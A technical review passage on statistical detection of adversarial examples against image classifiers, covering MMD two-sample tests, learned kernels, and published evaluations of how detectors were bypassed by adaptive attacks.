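For example, if the inputs are single numbers and $\sigma = 1$, the kernel is $\exp(-(x-y)^2/2)$. Two numbers that differ by 1 have a similarity of 0.607, and two that differ by 2 have a similarity of 0.135. For the samples {0, 1} and {1, 2}, the average similarity within each sample is (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607)/4 = 0.803. The average similarity between the samples is (0.607 + 0.135 + 1 + 0.607)/4 = 0.587. The squared MMD is therefore 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.587, or about 0.43. For {0, 1} and {3, 4}, the average similarity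 between the samples is 0.039, and the squared MMD rises to about 1.53.

With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, but it can be very small even when they clearly differ. In *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009) construct pairs of distributions whose densities differ by rapid oscillations, which the kernel smooths out, and show that their MMD can be arbitrarily close to zero. They note that finite samples from such a pair may show no significant difference.

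### The permutation test

To interpret an estimate of 0.43, we need to know what estimates two samples from the same distribution would give. The null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is below a threshold chosen in advance, usually 0.05, the test rejects the null hypothesis and the batch counts as suspicious.

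A permutation test pools the two samples, splits the pool at random into two groups of the original sizes, and computes the MMD again. After many repeats, the p-value is the share of splits with an MMD at least as large as the original. If the null hypothesis is true, the original split is like any other random split, so the test has exactly the false alarm rate that the user chose, as *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) notes. This holds for any kernel, but a poor one lowers the test's power, meaning its probability of detecting a real difference.

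In the example with {0, 1} and {3, 4}, there are six ways to choose which two of the four numbers form the first group. Swapping the two groups doesn't change the MMD, so there are only three distinct results. The squared MMD is 1.53 for the original split, 0.45 for {0, 4} against {1, 3}, and 0.34 for {0, 3} against {1, 4}. The original split has the largest value, but it and its swapped version are two of the six splits, so the p-value is 1/3. This is the lowest p-value possible for any four numbers split into two pairs. With three inputs in each group, the lowest possible p-value is 0.1, and with four it is 0.029, so a test with equal groups needs at least four inputs in each to reject at 0.05.

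Unequal groups relax this limit. A single suspect input can reach a p-value of 0.05 when compared with 19 clean ones, and 0.01 with 99. To do so, however, it must stand out more than any of the clean inputs would in its place, and a slightly altered image rarely does, so the main obstacle to testing one input is low power. Grosse and colleagues tried the kernel test and some simple outlier detectors on single inputs, and found that many of these methods couldn't handle high-dimensional data with good confidence. To catch individual inputs, they instead trained the classifier with an extra "outlier" class for adversarial examples.

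### What Grosse and colleagues found

The experiments used three datasets: MNIST, DREBIN and MicroRNA. DREBIN contains 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 are malicious. MicroRNA contains measurements from 3,966 blood serum samples, 1,280 of them from breast cancer patients. Each app was reduced to 955 yes-or-no features and each serum sample to five numbers.

FGSM was one of four attacks. The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) repeatedly changes the feature that contributes most to the wrong label, and altered about 20 pixels of an MNIST image. The other two attacks targeted simpler classifiers. One pushes inputs across a boundary of a support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes with flat boundaries. The other changes features to send an input down the wrong branch of a decision tree, which classifies inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions. The decision tree attack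 changed only about one pixel of an MNIST image.

Before running the test, they measured the MMD on sets of 1,000 MNIST images. Unaltered training and test images were 0.105 apart. FGSM with a budget of 0.275 raised this to 0.603, but JSMA raised it only to 0.14, and the decision tree attack left it at 0.1. Changes unrelated to an attack could have larger effects. Mirroring the digits gave 0.306, and subsampling them gave 2.159, more than any of the attacks. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *USAD* that a two-sample test checks whether distributions are equal, not whether inputs are adversarial, so harmless shifts can also trigger it.

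Grosse and colleagues used 10,000 rounds of resampling and a threshold of 0.05. They repeated each test 200 times with different random inputs and counted an attack as confidently detected only if all 200 tests rejected the null hypothesis. Clean batches passed about 95% of the time, as expected at this threshold. The table gives the smallest batch of adversarial inputs that they found sufficient for confident detection.

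| Dataset | FGSM | JSMA | SVM attack | Decision tree attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 100 | 10 | 500 not enough |
| DREBIN | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| MicroRNA | 50 | 10 | no result | 50 |

Some of these attacks were easy to detect. A budget of 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1 is a large change to every pixel. On DREBIN, FGSM and the SVM attack turn yes-or-no features into fractions, which no real app would have, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that a much simpler check would catch these attacks. Attacks that change few features test the method better, and on MNIST they were the hardest to detect.

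They then tried to reduce the batch size by testing each class separately, since a batch of sevens should be easier to compare with other sevens than with all ten digits. They grouped the adversarial inputs either by their original class or by the wrong class that the classifier assigned. Grouping by original class halved the batch needed to detect JSMA on MNIST, from 100 to 50, and 50 inputs were also enough to detect the decision tree attack. When they grouped by assigned class, detecting JSMA still took 100 inputs, and the test still missed the decision tree attack.

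Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assigned class generally works better, but in their table of batch sizes the original class does at least as well in every case. If the table is right, the improvement is hard to use, because a defender who receives an adversarial image sees only the label the classifier assigned.

An attacker can also hide a few adversarial inputs among many clean ones. If a share $s$ of the batch is adversarial, the MMD between the batch's distribution and the clean one is $s$ times its value for a fully adversarial batch, so the squared MMD is multiplied by $s^2$. With one adversarial input in five, the squared MMD is 4% of its full value. Grosse and colleagues found that detection became less reliable as they added clean inputs, especially in small batches.

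Zhou and colleagues report results for a later MMD test, which compares CIFAR-10 images by the classifier's features. On batches of 50 images, the test rejected 83% of fully adversarial batches, 34% of those that were 40% clean, and 5% of those that were 80% clean. At a threshold of 0.05, the 5% rate is no better than chance.

### The test fails against a stronger attack

Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own optimisation attack. They used the same approximation of the MMD and gave the defender favourable conditions, since one set held only clean images and the other was either entirely clean or entirely adversarial. They first confirmed that the test accepted two random sets of clean images as coming from the same distribution. When they replaced one set with adversarial images, the test still accepted the pair. It failed with 100 images on MNIST and with the whole test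 set of 10,000 images on CIFAR-10. This was the zero-knowledge setting, so the attacker did not try to evade the test.

The size of the changes probably explains much of the difference. On an undefended MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner's attack moved images by an average L2 distance of 2.05, while FGSM with a budget of 0.275 can move them by up to 7.7. On a CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner's attack moved images by an average of 0.169. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, that changes each value by about 0.003, which is less than one step on a scale of 0 to 255.

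With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD between clean images and altered versions of them can't exceed the average distance between each image and its altered version, divided by $\sigma$. Gretton and colleagues show that the smallest detectable MMD shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so an attack that produces a tenth of the MMD needs about a hundred times as many inputs to detect.

Carlini and Wagner argued that statistical tests won't detect adversarial examples without significant modification, since MMD is among the most powerful tests for high-dimensional data. But the clean and adversarial distributions do differ greatly. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was 91.5% accurate, so it mislabels 8.5% of clean inputs and essentially all adversarial ones. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels barely picks up this difference. Grosse and colleagues concede in a footnote that optimisation-based attacks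 defeat their approach, but add that these attacks take more computation.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, ran the Gaussian-kernel test on CIFAR-10 against six attacks, including FGSM and PGD, and it failed again. They attribute the failure to the Gaussian kernel and its untuned width, and replace that kernel with one learned from data.

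## Two-sample tests with learned kernels

Gao and colleagues argued that clean and adversarial images do come from different distributions, and that the earlier test was too weak to show it. They criticised the Gaussian kernel, its untuned width, and the permutation test, which assumes that all inputs are independent. That assumption fails when an attacker makes many adversarial images from one photograph.

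Tuning the width alone solved much of the problem. On CIFAR-10, a tuned Gaussian kernel was much better than an untuned one at detecting FGSM and the Square attack, which changes randomly placed squares and needs only the classifier's output scores. So attacked images differ measurably from clean ones even in their raw pixels, at least at the budgets tested, which ranged from 6/255 to 20/255.

### Comparing images by the classifier's features

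Their own test, semantic-aware MMD, uses features from the classifier that the attacker is trying to fool. Let $\phi(x)$ be the output of its second-to-last layer for image $x$. The kernel is

$$k(x,y) = \big[(1-\beta)\,\kappa(\phi(x),\phi(y)) + \beta\big]\,q(x,y)$$

where $\kappa$ is a Gaussian kernel on the features, $q$ is a Gaussian kernel on the pixels, and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. Including $\beta$ and $q$ ensures that the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, which a kernel on the features alone wouldn't guarantee. The test learns only $\beta$ and the widths of the two Gaussians. The classifier stays fixed.

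Suppose $x$ is a photograph of a cat and $y$ is the same photograph after an attack. The pixels are almost identical, so $q$ is close to 1 and a kernel on pixels alone would barely distinguish the two images. But if the attack has moved the features far enough apart, $\kappa$ is close to 0 and the overall similarity falls to about $\beta$.

Gao and colleagues chose the layer by comparing clean and attacked images at several depths of ResNet-18, an 18-layer classifier. The MMD was larger in late layers than in early ones. In a two-dimensional plot of the second-to-last layer, clean images clustered by class and attacked images did not. This isn't very surprising, because an attack can only change the label by changing the features the label depends on. These results support the view that attacked batches are OOD in the changed-process sense, but they don't show that any single attacked image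 has a low density.

### Tuning the kernel for test power

A kernel that gives a large MMD isn't necessarily a good one, because the estimate may also vary a lot from sample to sample. For two sets of $n$ images, the estimated squared MMD is roughly normal around its true value, with a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The test rejects the null hypothesis when $n$ times the estimate exceeds a threshold $r$. Leaving out a constant that allows for dependence between images, its power is approximately

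$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sigma} - \frac{r}{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The first term dominates for large $n$, so Gao and colleagues choose the kernel that maximises

$$J = \frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sigma}$$

Doubling $J$ increases the first term as much as using four times as many images.

To estimate $J$, they compute for each pair of positions $i$ and $j$

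$$H_{ij} = \big[k(x_i,x_j) - k(x_i,y_j)\big] + \big[k(y_i,y_j) - k(y_i,x_j)\big]$$

The average of $H_{ij}$ over all $i \ne j$ estimates the squared MMD. The estimate of $\sigma^2$ uses the average of $H_{ij}$ over $j$ for each $i$. It equals four times the variance of these averages, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The ratio is therefore higher when most of the images contribute to the difference than when a few unusual ones account for it.

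Gao and colleagues split both the clean set and the suspect set, tune the kernel by gradient ascent on one part of each, and compute the p-value on the rest. If the test used the same images for tuning and testing, the kernel would fit accidental differences between the two sets, and the test would reject clean batches too often. Splitting the sets avoids this, but the defender needs more suspect images.

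### The wild bootstrap

If an attacker makes four versions of each of 25 independent photographs, averages over the resulting 100 images vary more than averages over 100 independent images. A permutation test breaks up the groups of four when it shuffles the images, so it underestimates this variation and rejects too often.

The wild bootstrap leaves the images in order and multiplies each one's contribution to the MMD by a random weight. The weights follow

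$$W_t = e^{-1/l}\,W_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-e^{-2/l}}\;\eta_t$$

where each $\eta_t$ is an independent standard normal number and $l$ determines how long the weights stay correlated. Images close together in the sequence get similar weights, which preserves the dependence between them. Subtracting the average weight removes any real difference between the two sets, so what remains is chance variation. The p-value is the share of reweighted results at least as large as the original estimate.

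Gao and colleagues report that the tuned Gaussian test gave too many false alarms on dependent adversarial images when it used permutation, and that the wild bootstrap brought the false-alarm rate back to normal. But dependence probably doesn't matter much here.

A defender compares the suspect batch with clean images, so rejecting a batch full of near-copies of one adversarial image is not a false alarm. The problem arises only if the clean inputs depend on each other, as consecutive frames of a video do. Gao and colleagues also set $l$ to 0.2 because that value gave the false positive rate closest to 5% on clean images. At that value, the correlation between neighbouring weights is $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%, so the procedure treats the images as almost independent.

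### Results on sets of images

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 and sets of 500 images. Gao and colleagues tuned the kernel on 500 clean and 500 adversarial images, tested it on 100 random subsets of the remaining ones, and repeated this 20 times. The six attacks included FGSM, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Semantic-aware MMD had the highest power of the seven tests they compared. Its false positive rate was close to the intended 5%, at 5.3% on SVHN and 4.9% on a reduced version of ImageNet.

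The test still worked when the features came from a different network than the one under attack, which Gao and colleagues attribute to transferability. When they mixed clean images into PGD batches, the test's power stayed well above that of the other tests. But it needs fairly large batches. Zhou and colleagues later found that, against PGD with a budget of 4/255, it detected only 49% of fully adversarial batches of 20 images and 29% of batches of 10.

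Gao and colleagues suggest using the test to vet data. A company that buys labelled images from many annotators could check each annotator's contribution for adversarial images planted by a competitor. Batches of several hundred images are realistic in this setting, and the company can wait for the result.

Gao and colleagues also tried the MMD test with two sets of features that other researchers designed to detect adversarial images. One is based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from a class average relative to the usual spread. The other estimates the local intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which the data vary around the input. With either set, the test rejected clean batches far more than 5% of the time, so a high detection rate would mean little. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the features' sensitivity to any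 small change. That can't be the whole explanation, because a correct resampling test on independent inputs keeps its false positive rate whatever the features are. The way they computed the features may have made those of different images in a batch depend on each other.

### Does retraining the kernel stop an adaptive attacker?

Gao and colleagues claim that their test has a built-in defence against adaptive attacks. The defender tunes the kernel on part of the suspect data, so the attacker has to choose the images before the final kernel exists. They conclude that an adaptive attacker can only target a version with fixed parameters, so they ran two PGD attacks on that version. One minimised the estimate of $J$ alone, and the other also maximised the classifier's loss.

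| Attack | Share of images that fooled the classifier |
|---|---|
| Classifier only | 100% |
| Kernel only | 89.08% |
| Kernel and classifier together | 61.34% |

None of these attacks evaded the test. Gao and colleagues add that attacking the test makes the images less effective against the classifier. But the joint attack fooled the classifier less often than the attack that ignored the classifier. Adding the classifier's loss should have raised the success rate, so the low rate may be due more to poor optimisation of the joint attack than to a real conflict between fooling the classifier and evading the test.

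Retraining also adjusts only three numbers, while the features come from a fixed network that the attacker may know. Suppose the attacker alters photographs of cats until their features match those of clean dogs, and does the same for the other classes. If the features of the whole batch then follow the clean distribution, no width for the feature kernel will separate the batch from clean images, and the defender has to rely on the pixels. Such images may be hard to find within the budget, but the experiments didn't search for them. An attacker could also repeat the defender's tuning after every few steps and attack the updated kernel.

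Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) note in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* that adaptive attacks are difficult to design, so most detectors have not been fully evaluated. They propose a generic adaptive attack to fill this gap.

### Attacks on the tests themselves

*Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that small changes can fool two-sample tests as well as classifiers. The attacker starts with two different sets, such as one of cat photographs and one of dog photographs, and alters one set until the test no longer detects the difference.

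They first bound how far the attacker can change the estimated MMD. Let $S_P$ and $S_Q$ be the two sets, each with $n$ inputs of $d$ dimensions, and let $\tilde S_Q$ be the altered version of $S_Q$, with no single value changed by more than $\varepsilon$. They state that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Big|\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2(S_P,\tilde S_Q) - \widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2(S_P,S_Q)\Big| \le \frac{8L_2\varepsilon\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\log\tfrac{2}{\delta} + 2m\log(4R\sqrt{n})} + \frac{8L_1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

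Here $L_2$ limits how fast the kernel can change with its inputs, and $L_1$ limits how fast it can change with its $m$ parameters, whose size is at most $R$. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that an attack with a small budget remains hard to detect.

As stated, the bound is too strong. It shrinks towards zero as the sets grow, but an attacker can move every input in the same direction, and the resulting change in the MMD doesn't shrink. A simpler bound of $4L_2\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ follows from the limit on the kernel and holds for any attack and any $n$. It allows a larger change in the MMD when the images have more pixels or the kernel is more sensitive to small changes in its inputs.

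Xu and colleagues also derive a guaranteed minimum power, which falls as $\varepsilon$, $d$ and $L_2$ increase. The power itself may not fall with this minimum, so their experiments are stronger evidence. The attack uses PGD to minimise the estimate of $J$, altering all the images in the set together. To fool several tests at once, it minimises a weighted sum of their criteria. The table shows the power on sets of 500 images, with budgets of 0.05 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

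| Test | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned Gaussian kernel | 90% | 10% | 100% | 28% |
| Kernel built on a trained network | 100% | 9% | 100% | 19% |
| Six tests, rejecting if any one does | 100% | 21% | 100% | 43% |
| Kernel trained against attacks | 100% | 98% | 100% | 91% |

The last row shows their defence, which trains the kernel by repeatedly altering one set to minimise $J$ and then adjusting the kernel to maximise $J$ on the altered set. This worked well on images but poorly elsewhere. On particle physics data, the power was 53% without an attack and 23% with one. The attack on the trained kernel also had to minimise the criteria of six other tests at the same time, so an attack on that kernel alone might reduce the power further.

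These experiments show that keeping the parameters secret gives limited protection. On MNIST, when the attacker trained substitute tests and attacked those instead, the power of the network-based kernel fell from 100% to 56%, and that of the tuned Gaussian kernel fell from 90% to 15%. The experiments don't settle the dispute about retraining, because they didn't test semantic-aware MMD and the defender trained each kernel before the attack.

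An attacker using adversarial examples has to fool a classifier as well as the test, which makes the task harder. But the attacker starts from clean images that already pass the test, and only has to avoid changing them too much.

### Scoring single images with a diffusion model

Many systems have to accept or reject each image as it arrives. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, adapted the MMD to this case using the score, which is the gradient of the log density with respect to the image:

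$$\nabla_x \log p(x)$$

The score points towards more probable images nearby. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, it is $-x$, so its magnitude grows with the distance from the centre. A diffusion model can estimate the score of a noisy image because it learns to remove noise, and the change it makes to the image is proportional to the score.

One score from one image carries too little information to be reliable. The expected perturbation score therefore averages over many noisy copies:

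$$\mathrm{EPS}(x) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla \log p_t(x_t)\big]$$

where $x_t$ is the image with noise of strength $t$ added, and $p_t$ is the density of clean images with the same amount of noise. The detector then computes the MMD between the result for the test image and the results for a set of clean images. Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove that this MMD is larger between natural and adversarial images than among natural ones.

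With a Gaussian kernel and only one test image $y$, the squared MMD varies only with the average similarity between $y$ and the clean images. The average similarity among the clean images doesn't depend on $y$, and the similarity of $y$ to itself is always 1. So the detector works like an ordinary novelty detector, and someone has to set its threshold using clean data.

The detector performs well against attacks that don't target it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, report an AUROC of 99.2% on ImageNet against a previously unseen variant of FGSM. But the detector took 397 seconds to process 100 images, about four seconds each. Wang and colleagues also say that existing detectors perform poorly against attacks that use generative models, because these concentrate the changes in detailed areas instead of spreading them evenly across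 the image. According to Zhou and colleagues, the detector is vulnerable to adaptive attacks that themselves use diffusion models.

Wang and colleagues instead train a detector on imitation attacks. They fit a normal distribution to the changes that FGSM makes, vary its mean and covariance at random, and add the resulting noise to selected parts of clean images. They then train a network to tell these images from unaltered ones. On the same ImageNet test, the network had an AUROC of 99.3% and took about five seconds per 100 images.

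### Detecting a batch and then denoising it

Rejecting a whole batch also discards any clean images in it. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD* (also known as *One Stone, Two Birds*), propose cleaning suspicious batches instead. They tune a kernel of the same form as Gao and colleagues' on clean and adversarial images, then freeze it. Next they train a denoiser, a network that tries to restore adversarial images with added random noise. Training minimises the MMD between restored and clean images, plus a small penalty for restored images that the classifier gets wrong.

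In use, the system compares each batch of 100 images with a batch of clean ones. If the MMD is below a threshold, the images go straight to the classifier. Otherwise they go through the denoiser first.

Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this to work against adaptive attackers. If $R_C$ and $R_A$ are the classifier's error rates on clean and adversarial inputs, and the true labels don't change, then

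$$R_A \le R_C + d_1$$

where $d_1$ is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. An attacker who makes the distributions more alike must therefore eventually cause fewer errors. This is correct, but the detector measures the MMD and not $d_1$. If the error rate is 5% on clean images and 100% on adversarial ones, $d_1$ is at least 0.95, yet the MMD can still be tiny, as it was for the Carlini–Wagner attack on the original test. The inequality doesn't prevent an attacker from reducing the MMD while still fooling the classifier every time.

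The experimental results are better evidence. The adaptive attack was a form of PGD that targets the whole system and averages its gradients over repeated runs to account for randomness. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the system had 94.2% clean accuracy and 67.5% robust accuracy, compared with 87.5% and 63.4% for the most robust competing defence on the same type of network. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, it had 78.6% clean accuracy and 53.9% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% and 42.2% for the best competitor.

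The comparison favours the new method because it can use the whole batch to detect an attack, while the competing defences handle each image separately. That advantage disappears when clean and adversarial images arrive together. As the adversarial share of a batch rose to 30%, overall accuracy fell from over 90% to about 80%, because the detector often passed the whole batch as clean. With larger shares, the system sent most batches to the denoiser and accuracy fell to about 70%. An attacker who can hide a few adversarial images among many clean ones may therefore reach the undefended classifier.

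### Measuring spread and stability

Zhou and colleagues argue that the MMD itself limits detection in small batches, because it compares average positions in the space defined by the kernel. Attacks may also change how spread out the features are and how they react to noise. Their test, USAD (Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection), measures both effects directly.

With a Gaussian kernel, the spread $V$ of a batch is 1 minus the average similarity between its images' features. The variance discrepancy is the squared difference in spread between the clean batch $X$ and the suspect batch $Y$:

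$$\mathrm{VD} = (V_X - V_Y)^2$$

For single numbers with a kernel width of 1, the spread of {0, 1} is 1 − 0.607 = 0.393 and that of {0, 2} is 1 − 0.135 = 0.865, so their variance discrepancy is about 0.22. The set {3, 4} has the same spread as {0, 1}, so the discrepancy between those two is zero, even though their squared MMD was 1.53 in the earlier example. The new statistic therefore cannot detect some differences that the MMD detects easily.

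To measure stability, USAD adds random noise to each image several times and records how its features vary together, as a covariance matrix. It then computes an MMD between the matrices of the clean images and those of the suspect images. Zhou and colleagues call this the perturbation-based covariance discrepancy, or PCD. They combine the two statistics into

$$T = \begin{pmatrix}\mathrm{VD} & \mathrm{PCD}\end{pmatrix}\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}\mathrm{VD}\\ \mathrm{PCD}\end{pmatrix}$$

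where $\hat\Sigma$ describes how the two vary, separately and together, when both batches are clean. This keeps the test from counting the same evidence twice. A permutation test then limits the false positive rate to 5%.

Against PGD on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, USAD detected every batch of 10 images. The best test that combines several MMD kernels detected 75% of them. In the adaptive evaluation, the attacker maximised the classifier's loss while minimising the statistic of the test being evaluated.

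| Statistic | 10 images, ordinary PGD | 10 images, adaptive | 50 images, ordinary PGD | 50 images, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance discrepancy | 100% | 19% | 100% | 61% |
| Covariance discrepancy | 49% | 39% | 100% | 91% |
| USAD | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

The variance discrepancy accounts for most of USAD's success against ordinary attacks, but attackers can easily suppress it. In batches of 50 with only 10 adversarial images, its detection rate was 78% alone, compared with 35% for the combined test. Adding the covariance discrepancy reduces power somewhat in such batches but makes the test much harder to evade. The adaptive results are encouraging, but they come from one type of attack and may only reflect that a combined statistic is harder for PGD to optimise.

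Like other two-sample tests, USAD can reject a batch because of a harmless shift, although the one Zhou and colleagues examined was easy to tell apart from an attack. USAD also needs clean reference images that resemble those it will be used on. To find the images responsible for a rejection, Zhou and colleagues suggest ranking the images in the batch by how much each contributes to the statistic. The guarantee on false positives applies only to the batch, so it doesn't limit how many clean images rank near the top.

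## Ten detectors bypassed in 2017

Two-sample tests need a batch of inputs, but most early detectors worked on one image at a time. Carlini and Wagner tested ten defences from the first seven papers on detecting adversarial examples, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 or both. Each defence relied on a property that its designers thought adversarial examples had and clean images lacked.

Carlini and Wagner first ran their optimisation attack against the classifier alone, then designed adaptive attacks against most of the defences. The adaptive attacks nearly always succeeded, so how much they had to change the image is more informative than their success rate. On undefended networks, the average L2 distance between the original and altered images was 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10. A defence that raises these figures a lot has some value even if the attack still works, because people may notice the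 larger changes.

### Networks trained to recognize attacks

The most direct approach is to show a network many adversarial examples and train it to recognize them. Grosse and colleagues did this by adding an "outlier" class. They trained an ordinary classifier, attacked its training images, and trained a new classifier on the clean images with their usual labels and the attacked ones labeled "outlier". On MNIST, the new classifier classified 99.8% of FGSM images with a budget of 0.2 and 83.8% of JSMA images as outliers. It wrongly rejected about 0.5% of clean images.

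Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, left the classifier unchanged and trained a second network to distinguish clean images from adversarial ones, with over 99% accuracy. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to a hidden layer of the classifier, so the detector took features as input instead of pixels.

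All three assumed that adversarial changes follow a pattern a network can learn. They do, but the pattern depends heavily on the attack. Gong and colleagues trained a detector on FGSM images with a budget of 0.03. It caught 99.97% of new images with that budget but only 0.3% of those with a budget of 0.01. When Grosse and colleagues trained the outlier class on FGSM alone, it caught fewer than 10% of JSMA images, though training on JSMA gave good protection against FGSM.

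A defender can train on several attacks at once, and Carlini and Wagner trained these detectors on their own attack. On MNIST, the extra class then caught 98.5% of new adversarial examples and Gong and colleagues' detector caught 98%, as long as the attacker did not try to evade them. On CIFAR-10, these two detectors caught 70% but also rejected 40% of clean images. Metzen and colleagues' detector did better on CIFAR-10, catching 81% and rejecting 28% of clean images, but it had caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images.

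False positives are still a problem for detectors of this kind. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) describes one for particle physics that was trained only on simulated collisions and also rejects some unaltered real collisions.

### Treating "detected" as one more class

An attacker can bypass the outlier class by running the usual attack on the new classifier with a wrong digit as the target. An image classified as that digit is not classified as an outlier. This attack succeeded every time and raised the average distance only from 2.05 to 2.26. After this result, Grosse and colleagues acknowledged the weakness in a footnote about optimisation-based attacks. Levi and Kontorovich (2024) have since used the related idea of splitting every class into a clean and an adversarial one, but they aim to classify attacked images correctly rather than reject them.

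When the detector is a separate network, the attacker can merge it with the classifier. Let $Z(x)_i$ be the classifier's logits for its $N$ classes, and let $D(x)$ be the detector's output, which is positive when it judges the image adversarial. Carlini and Wagner define a combined classifier with $N+1$ classes:

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z(x)_i & \text{if } i \le N \\ (D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j Z(x)_j & \text{if } i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

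As long as the largest logit is positive, the extra class wins exactly when the detector would reject the image. Suppose the largest logit is 8, for "cat". If $D(x) = 0.5$, the extra class scores 12 and wins. If $D(x) = -0.5$, it scores 4 and the image passes as a cat. The attacker runs the ordinary attack on $G$ with the target "dog". The attack succeeds only if the logit for "dog" is higher than those of all the other classes, including the extra one, so any image that succeeds fools both the classifier and the detector.

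This attack evaded Gong and colleagues' detector every time, with an average distance of 2.31 on MNIST. Against Metzen and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10, the distance rose by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, and the changes were still invisible.

Keeping the detector secret hardly helped. Carlini and Wagner trained two classifiers with an outlier class on separate halves of the MNIST training set, then attacked one using only the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time both with and without the outlier class, at average distances of 5.3 and 5.1 respectively.

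All three teams had also attacked their own detectors. Grosse and colleagues ran FGSM and JSMA against the new classifier itself, but both attacks are weaker than Carlini and Wagner's. Gong and colleagues applied a second round of FGSM, aimed at the detector, to images that already fooled the classifier. The detector still caught all of these images, so Gong and colleagues called it robust. But it also rejected nearly every clean image they attacked the same way. The second round probably just added more of the pattern the detector had learned to recognize.

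Metzen and colleagues used a better attack, which took many small steps, each combining the gradient of the classifier's loss with that of the detector's. With a weight of 0.3 or 0.4 on the detector's gradient, the attack reduced detection almost to chance while the classifier's accuracy fell below 30%. They then retrained the detector against this attack, and its accuracy stayed above 70%, where guessing gives 50%. Carlini and Wagner seem to have tested only the version trained on fixed examples, so their result doesn't directly cover the retrained one. Still, a detector with 70% accuracy on a balanced test set would raise many false alarms wherever attacks are rare.

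### Principal components and the blank borders of MNIST

Three of the defences use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the training images vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The early components of a photograph describe broad areas of light and dark, and the late ones mostly describe fine detail.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, reported that adversarial images have unusual weight on the late components. They divided each component's coefficient by its standard deviation over the training images and used the variance of the last coefficients as a score. On MNIST, the AUROC was 100% against both FGSM and an iterated attack. On CIFAR-10, it was 100% against FGSM and 92.8% against the iterated attack.

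The MNIST scores were suspiciously extreme, with every FGSM image more than 10 billion standard deviations above the average clean image. Carlini and Wagner traced them to the dataset's blank borders. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the pixels around the edge are almost always exactly 0. The last 74 of the 784 components describe mainly these pixels and account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the total variance. Dividing by such a small standard deviation produces an enormous coefficient even when the border is only faintly grey. The detector was therefore mostly checking whether the border was blank. On CIFAR-10, which has no blank borders, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean images and those from their attack.

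Hendrycks and Gimpel had tried to evade the detector themselves. They added a penalty that grows without limit as the score approaches the edge of the normal range. With this penalty, their search found no adversarial MNIST digits and failed for 92% of CIFAR-10 images. They took this as evidence that evasion is difficult, though they warned that future attacks might bypass the detector completely. The penalty is undefined outside the normal range, and on MNIST almost any step leaves that range, so the search probably failed because of its method and not because evasion is difficult. Carlini and Wagner evaded the detector more simply, by changing the early components and leaving the late ones unchanged.

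Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, proposed discarding the late principal components and training the classifier on the rest. Strictly speaking, this is a different classifier rather than a detector. If adversarial examples depend on late components, an attacker limited to the early ones should have to make much larger changes.

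Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such classifiers on MNIST, keeping between 9 and 784 components. Fooling the best one, which kept 25, took changes nearly three times as large as fooling the one that kept all 784. But these were simple fully connected networks, which are easy to fool. An undefended convolutional network, the usual design for images, was more accurate and harder to fool. Removing the late components from a convolutional network's input images didn't make it more robust, so attacks can work without those components, even if they normally disturb them.

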